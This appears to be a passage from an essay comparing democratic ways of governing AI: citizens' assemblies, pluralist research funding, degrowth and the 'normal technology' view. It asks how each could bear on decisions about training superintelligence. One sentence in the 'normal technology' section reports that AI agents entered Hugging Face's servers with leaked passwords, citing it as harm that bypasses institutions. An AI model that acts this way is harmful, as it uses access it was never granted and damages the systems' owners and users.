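Citizens' assemblies are meant to shift decisions about AI to members of the public. Organisers choose members by lot, as courts choose jurors, and give them time to question experts before they make recommendations. O'Sullivan proposes giving such assemblies real authority over whether a city uses facial recognition or software that predicts crime.

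In October 2019 the French government brought together 150 people, chosen to resemble the population, and asked them how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030 without being unfair to the poor. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without a filter" to parliament, the voters or regulators. After seven sessions, the group delivered 149 proposals in June 2020, including a moratorium on 5G mobile networks until studies of their effects on health and the climate were complete.

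The moratorium was not among the three proposals Macron rejected. But in September he told technology entrepreneurs that France would adopt 5G, and mocked opponents for wanting to go back to oil lamps and the "Amish model". The government began auctioning the 5G frequencies about two weeks later, and four operators paid €2.8 billion for them.

In December the High Council on Climate, an official advisory body, estimated that 5G could add between 2.7 and 6.7 million tonnes a year to France's carbon footprint by 2030. The citizens had wanted to wait for a study of this sort, but it came out eleven weeks after the auction. At their last meeting, in February 2021, the citizens gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for its treatment of their proposals.

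The moratorium may have been a bad idea, since faster networks are useful and the health fears had little support. But the case matters here because 150 people studied a technology and asked for a pause, and the rollout went ahead on schedule anyway. Ireland's assembly on abortion did better because the government put the question to a referendum and the law stayed as it was while people deliberated.

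An assembly on superintelligence would face a worse version of the French problem, because AI companies release new models every few months. If the assembly took nine months to report, the companies could have trained several models in that time. It would need a pause on the largest training runs while it met, which only a government could order.

### The pluralist programme

Assemblies and unions respond to AI systems that others have designed. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) want funders to pay for different kinds of systems. They object to three aims they see at OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook: building AI that outperforms people, building AI that works without them, and concentrating decisions among a few engineers. They point out that Microsoft put $1 billion into GPT-3 through OpenAI, which then had about 150 employees. They estimate that this was roughly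 as much money per employee as the Soviet planning agency directed in 1975. The paper discloses that some of its seven authors worked for Microsoft.

They propose complementarity, participation and mutualism in place of these aims. Machines should add to what people can do, people should help set the goals, and many approaches should develop side by side and borrow from one another. Communities whose data trains a model should have a say in its design and a share of the profits. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) makes a related case, noting that researchers disagree about what intelligence and generality are. *What if AI systems weren’t chatbots?* (2026) calls for more systems that people do not talk to, including AI built as modular infrastructure.

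The pluralists' best evidence is historical. In the early 1960s J. C. R. Licklider, who hoped for a "symbiosis" of people and computers, ran an office at the Pentagon's research agency. He funded the work that became the internet, and he backed Douglas Engelbart, who demonstrated the mouse and on-screen windows in 1968. Engelbart had set out to compete with the early vision of thinking machines. Computing could therefore develop in more than one way, and the work on helping people think and communicate was hugely successful. But the American military funded this work, and a technology that begins as an alternative may not remain one. Microsoft, which grew rich on personal computers, went on to fund OpenAI.

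The same thing happened with one of their own examples, Copilot, an assistant that suggests code to programmers. Siddarth and colleagues praised it because it worked with people instead of replacing them. Five years later, AI writes most of the production code at Google DeepMind. Whether a tool complements workers depends on how good it is and how employers use it, so funders cannot guarantee that result through their choice of projects.

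The paper's most ambitious case is Taiwan. Activists who had built software for finding agreement during the 2014 protests went on to advise ministers, and one of them, Audrey Tang, became digital minister. By 2021 more than half of the country's 24 million people had taken part in its two online platforms, vTaiwan and Join. The paper doesn't explain what counts as taking part, and signing a petition involves much less than deliberating. In the best-known example, an online consultation in 2015 shaped the rules under which Uber could operate, though the government was free to ignore the results.

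Siddarth and colleagues admit that they have no overall measure of how much good the pluralist projects have done because, they say, research programmes do not measure this sort of value. That is a reason to start measuring it. Until somebody does, funders have to rely on individual successes.

In response to the argument about China, they say that if the United States and China race to build AI that centralises control, both will end up with centralised control, and the West will have lost what it was trying to protect. This is a persuasive warning about how to compete, but it will not satisfy someone who would rather live under an unaccountable American company than an unaccountable foreign army.

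### Degrowth

Pueyo thinks that the trouble lies in competition between firms, and supports this with a thought experiment. Suppose that engineers have learned to make superintelligence do exactly what its owners want, and that governments leave markets alone. Firms grow mainly by reinvesting the earnings they keep. In simplified form, Pueyo writes these as

RE = F − wL − (i + δ)K − g

Here F is what firms produce, wL is wages, iK is payments to the owners of capital, δK is wear on machines and buildings, and g is taxes. Anything that reduces wages, dividends or taxes leaves firms more to reinvest.

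An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this could work. Two firms each start with capital of 100. One treats its workers, shareholders and government generously, and retains earnings equal to 5 per cent of its capital each year. The other pays them less and retains 25 per cent. If these rates hold and both firms reinvest everything they retain, after ten years the generous firm has 163 and the other has 931. The generous firm's share of their combined capital has fallen from a half to 15 per cent, without anyone having to plan it.

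Dividends are a cost to a firm, just as wages are, so Pueyo expects the process to turn eventually against shareholders and senior managers too. Firms run by software, with no effective owners, would outgrow the rest. Pueyo finds some hope in this, because it gives the rich a reason to want a different system. The weak step in the argument is the disappearance of the owners. Shareholders can sell a company, replace its board or demand its cash, and they would have to lose those powers before a firm could grow at their expense.

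Pueyo proposes degrowth, under which big firms would become democratic. Each would publish a "common good balance sheet", an audited set of social and environmental indicators, so that customers and governments could favour firms that pay well and use few resources. One indicator could show how dangerous a firm's software is. Many businesses already use such balance sheets, but no country has reorganised its economy around them.

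Of these proposals, degrowth would do most to cut off the money that frontier AI needs. But Pueyo's own argument about selection applies to countries as well as firms, since a country that chose to stop growing could fall behind one that did not. Pueyo therefore wants to bring the global market under democratic control as a key early step, so one of the hardest tasks comes near the beginning. Pueyo also concedes that people would still find it difficult to decide democratically how far AI should go.

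### Normal technology and institutional reform

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject determinism without asking for a new economic system. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that changing how organisations work takes longer than inventing a method or turning it into products, so they expect the largest economic effects to take decades. They also expect people and organisations to stay in control, with more and more jobs consisting of controlling AI.

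Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained a few months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that "normal" does not mean dull or predictable. Seeing AI as normal leads them to oppose drastic measures against superintelligence, a concept they consider incoherent as people usually define it. They argue that if AI is normal, such measures would make its ordinary harms worse. For instance, a law that allowed only two licensed companies to train large models could give those companies enormous power over everybody else. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the ability to absorb accidents and attacks whatever their cause.

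By November 2026 the emphasis had changed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. They chart attitudes to AI on two axes, by how seriously people take its power and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. They say that many AI executives take the power seriously but ignore the bottlenecks, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who think only of slowing the technology down. People who defend existing professions and rules make the opposite mistake. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously, and have started a research organisation called STABL to do so.

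They use medicine as an example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new drug takes four years to discover and eight years to test. If AI made discovery instantaneous, the total would fall from twelve years to eight. If trials were then shortened to four years and remained equally safe, the total would fall to four. The second gain depends on hospitals, regulators and volunteers, so people who want the benefits of AI still have many decisions to make themselves.

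Researchers asked leading AI agents to do open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The researchers see a growing gap between how agents perform on such work and on tasks that a computer can check. This gap fits the uneven results that OpenAI reported for its agents, although it may not last.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the 2025 essay became popular mainly because people want it to be true, and that it underestimates what superintelligent AI could change. The theory's weakest point is harm that bypasses institutions. A hospital has to adopt an AI system before the system can misdiagnose its patients, but the agents that entered Hugging Face's servers with leaked passwords in 2026 did not need Hugging Face to adopt them. Bottlenecks don't slow people who break the rules, so Kapoor and colleagues recommend a broad range of defences.

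Other critics think the word "normal" concedes too much. *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026), a talk for a series on AI in education, treats the word as rhetoric. This criticism has some merit, because schools have banned plenty of normal technologies, and calling a chatbot normal does not show that a classroom needs one. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars as an obstacle to progress, since the cars are safer than human drivers. A taxi driver might accept the safety figures and still object to losing their livelihood.

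Kapoor and colleagues also keep part of the determinism they reject. They deny that machines will determine what happens to society, but they take rapid improvement as given and ask institutions to adapt to it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reject determinism more firmly. They call it a scandal that 1990s science fiction still shapes the debate, and deny that artificial general intelligence promises a bureaucracy without human beings. If they are right, people will keep arguing inside their organisations however capable the software becomes.

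### What these arrangements could do about superintelligence

Most of these experiments are small, but they have a more important limitation than size. For each one, the table shows who would decide whether to train a superintelligence in a country, assuming the experiment worked perfectly nationwide.

| Arrangement | Who would decide |
|---|---|
| Community-led research | AI companies |
| Indigenous data governance | AI companies, without those communities' data |
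| Union bargaining | AI companies, unless their own engineers organised |
| Public or cooperative computing | the government, or the cooperative's members |
| Citizens' assemblies with binding powers | people chosen by lot, or voters in a referendum |
| Pluralist research funding | AI companies that have their own money |
| Degrowth | democratic firms with much less to spend |
| Institutional reform | AI companies, in a better-prepared society |

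Only three of the eight clearly take the decision away from today's companies. The other five change how people use AI, who profits from it or what alternatives people have. These changes matter a great deal to a nurse or a warehouse worker, and a society that has practised making such choices may be better prepared to make the larger decision. But someone who believes that superintelligence could kill everybody will find these five inadequate.

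Local refusal can protect a town's own water and electricity from a giant data centre, but the company can build it elsewhere. If 100 towns decide independently and each has a 95 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. Similarly, after San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, officers asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

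Stopping superintelligence would therefore require an authority that covers every town, with inspectors who can enter a data centre and officials who can shut it down. This is awkward for critics who object to centralised control. Pueyo hopes a less powerful authority would be enough, because in a changed culture the friends and colleagues of people working on dangerous AI might notice and interfere. That would still be a kind of policing, without the protection that a court gives suspects.

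A central power can be narrow, however. Governments strictly control plutonium without deciding how households heat their homes. A national limit on the largest training runs could leave every other decision about AI to cities, workplaces and communities, as long as dangerous systems need amounts of computing that are hard to hide. If a laptop were ever enough to train one, enforcing the limit would mean searching homes, which the pluralists would have good reason to fear.

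Rival countries are a problem for some of these arrangements, such as degrowth, but not for others. A screenwriters' contract or collective consent over health records barely reduces a country's military strength. Taiwan experimented with online democracy while making most of the world's advanced chips.

Several of the alternatives might still lead to superintelligence. A public laboratory or a large enough cooperative could build it. A citizens' assembly that heard from patients with incurable diseases might decide that the risk was worth taking. Critics who object only that a few companies are making the choice would have to accept that decision. Those who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone would oppose building it even if an assembly approved, and they would want the law to prevent any single vote from authorizing it.
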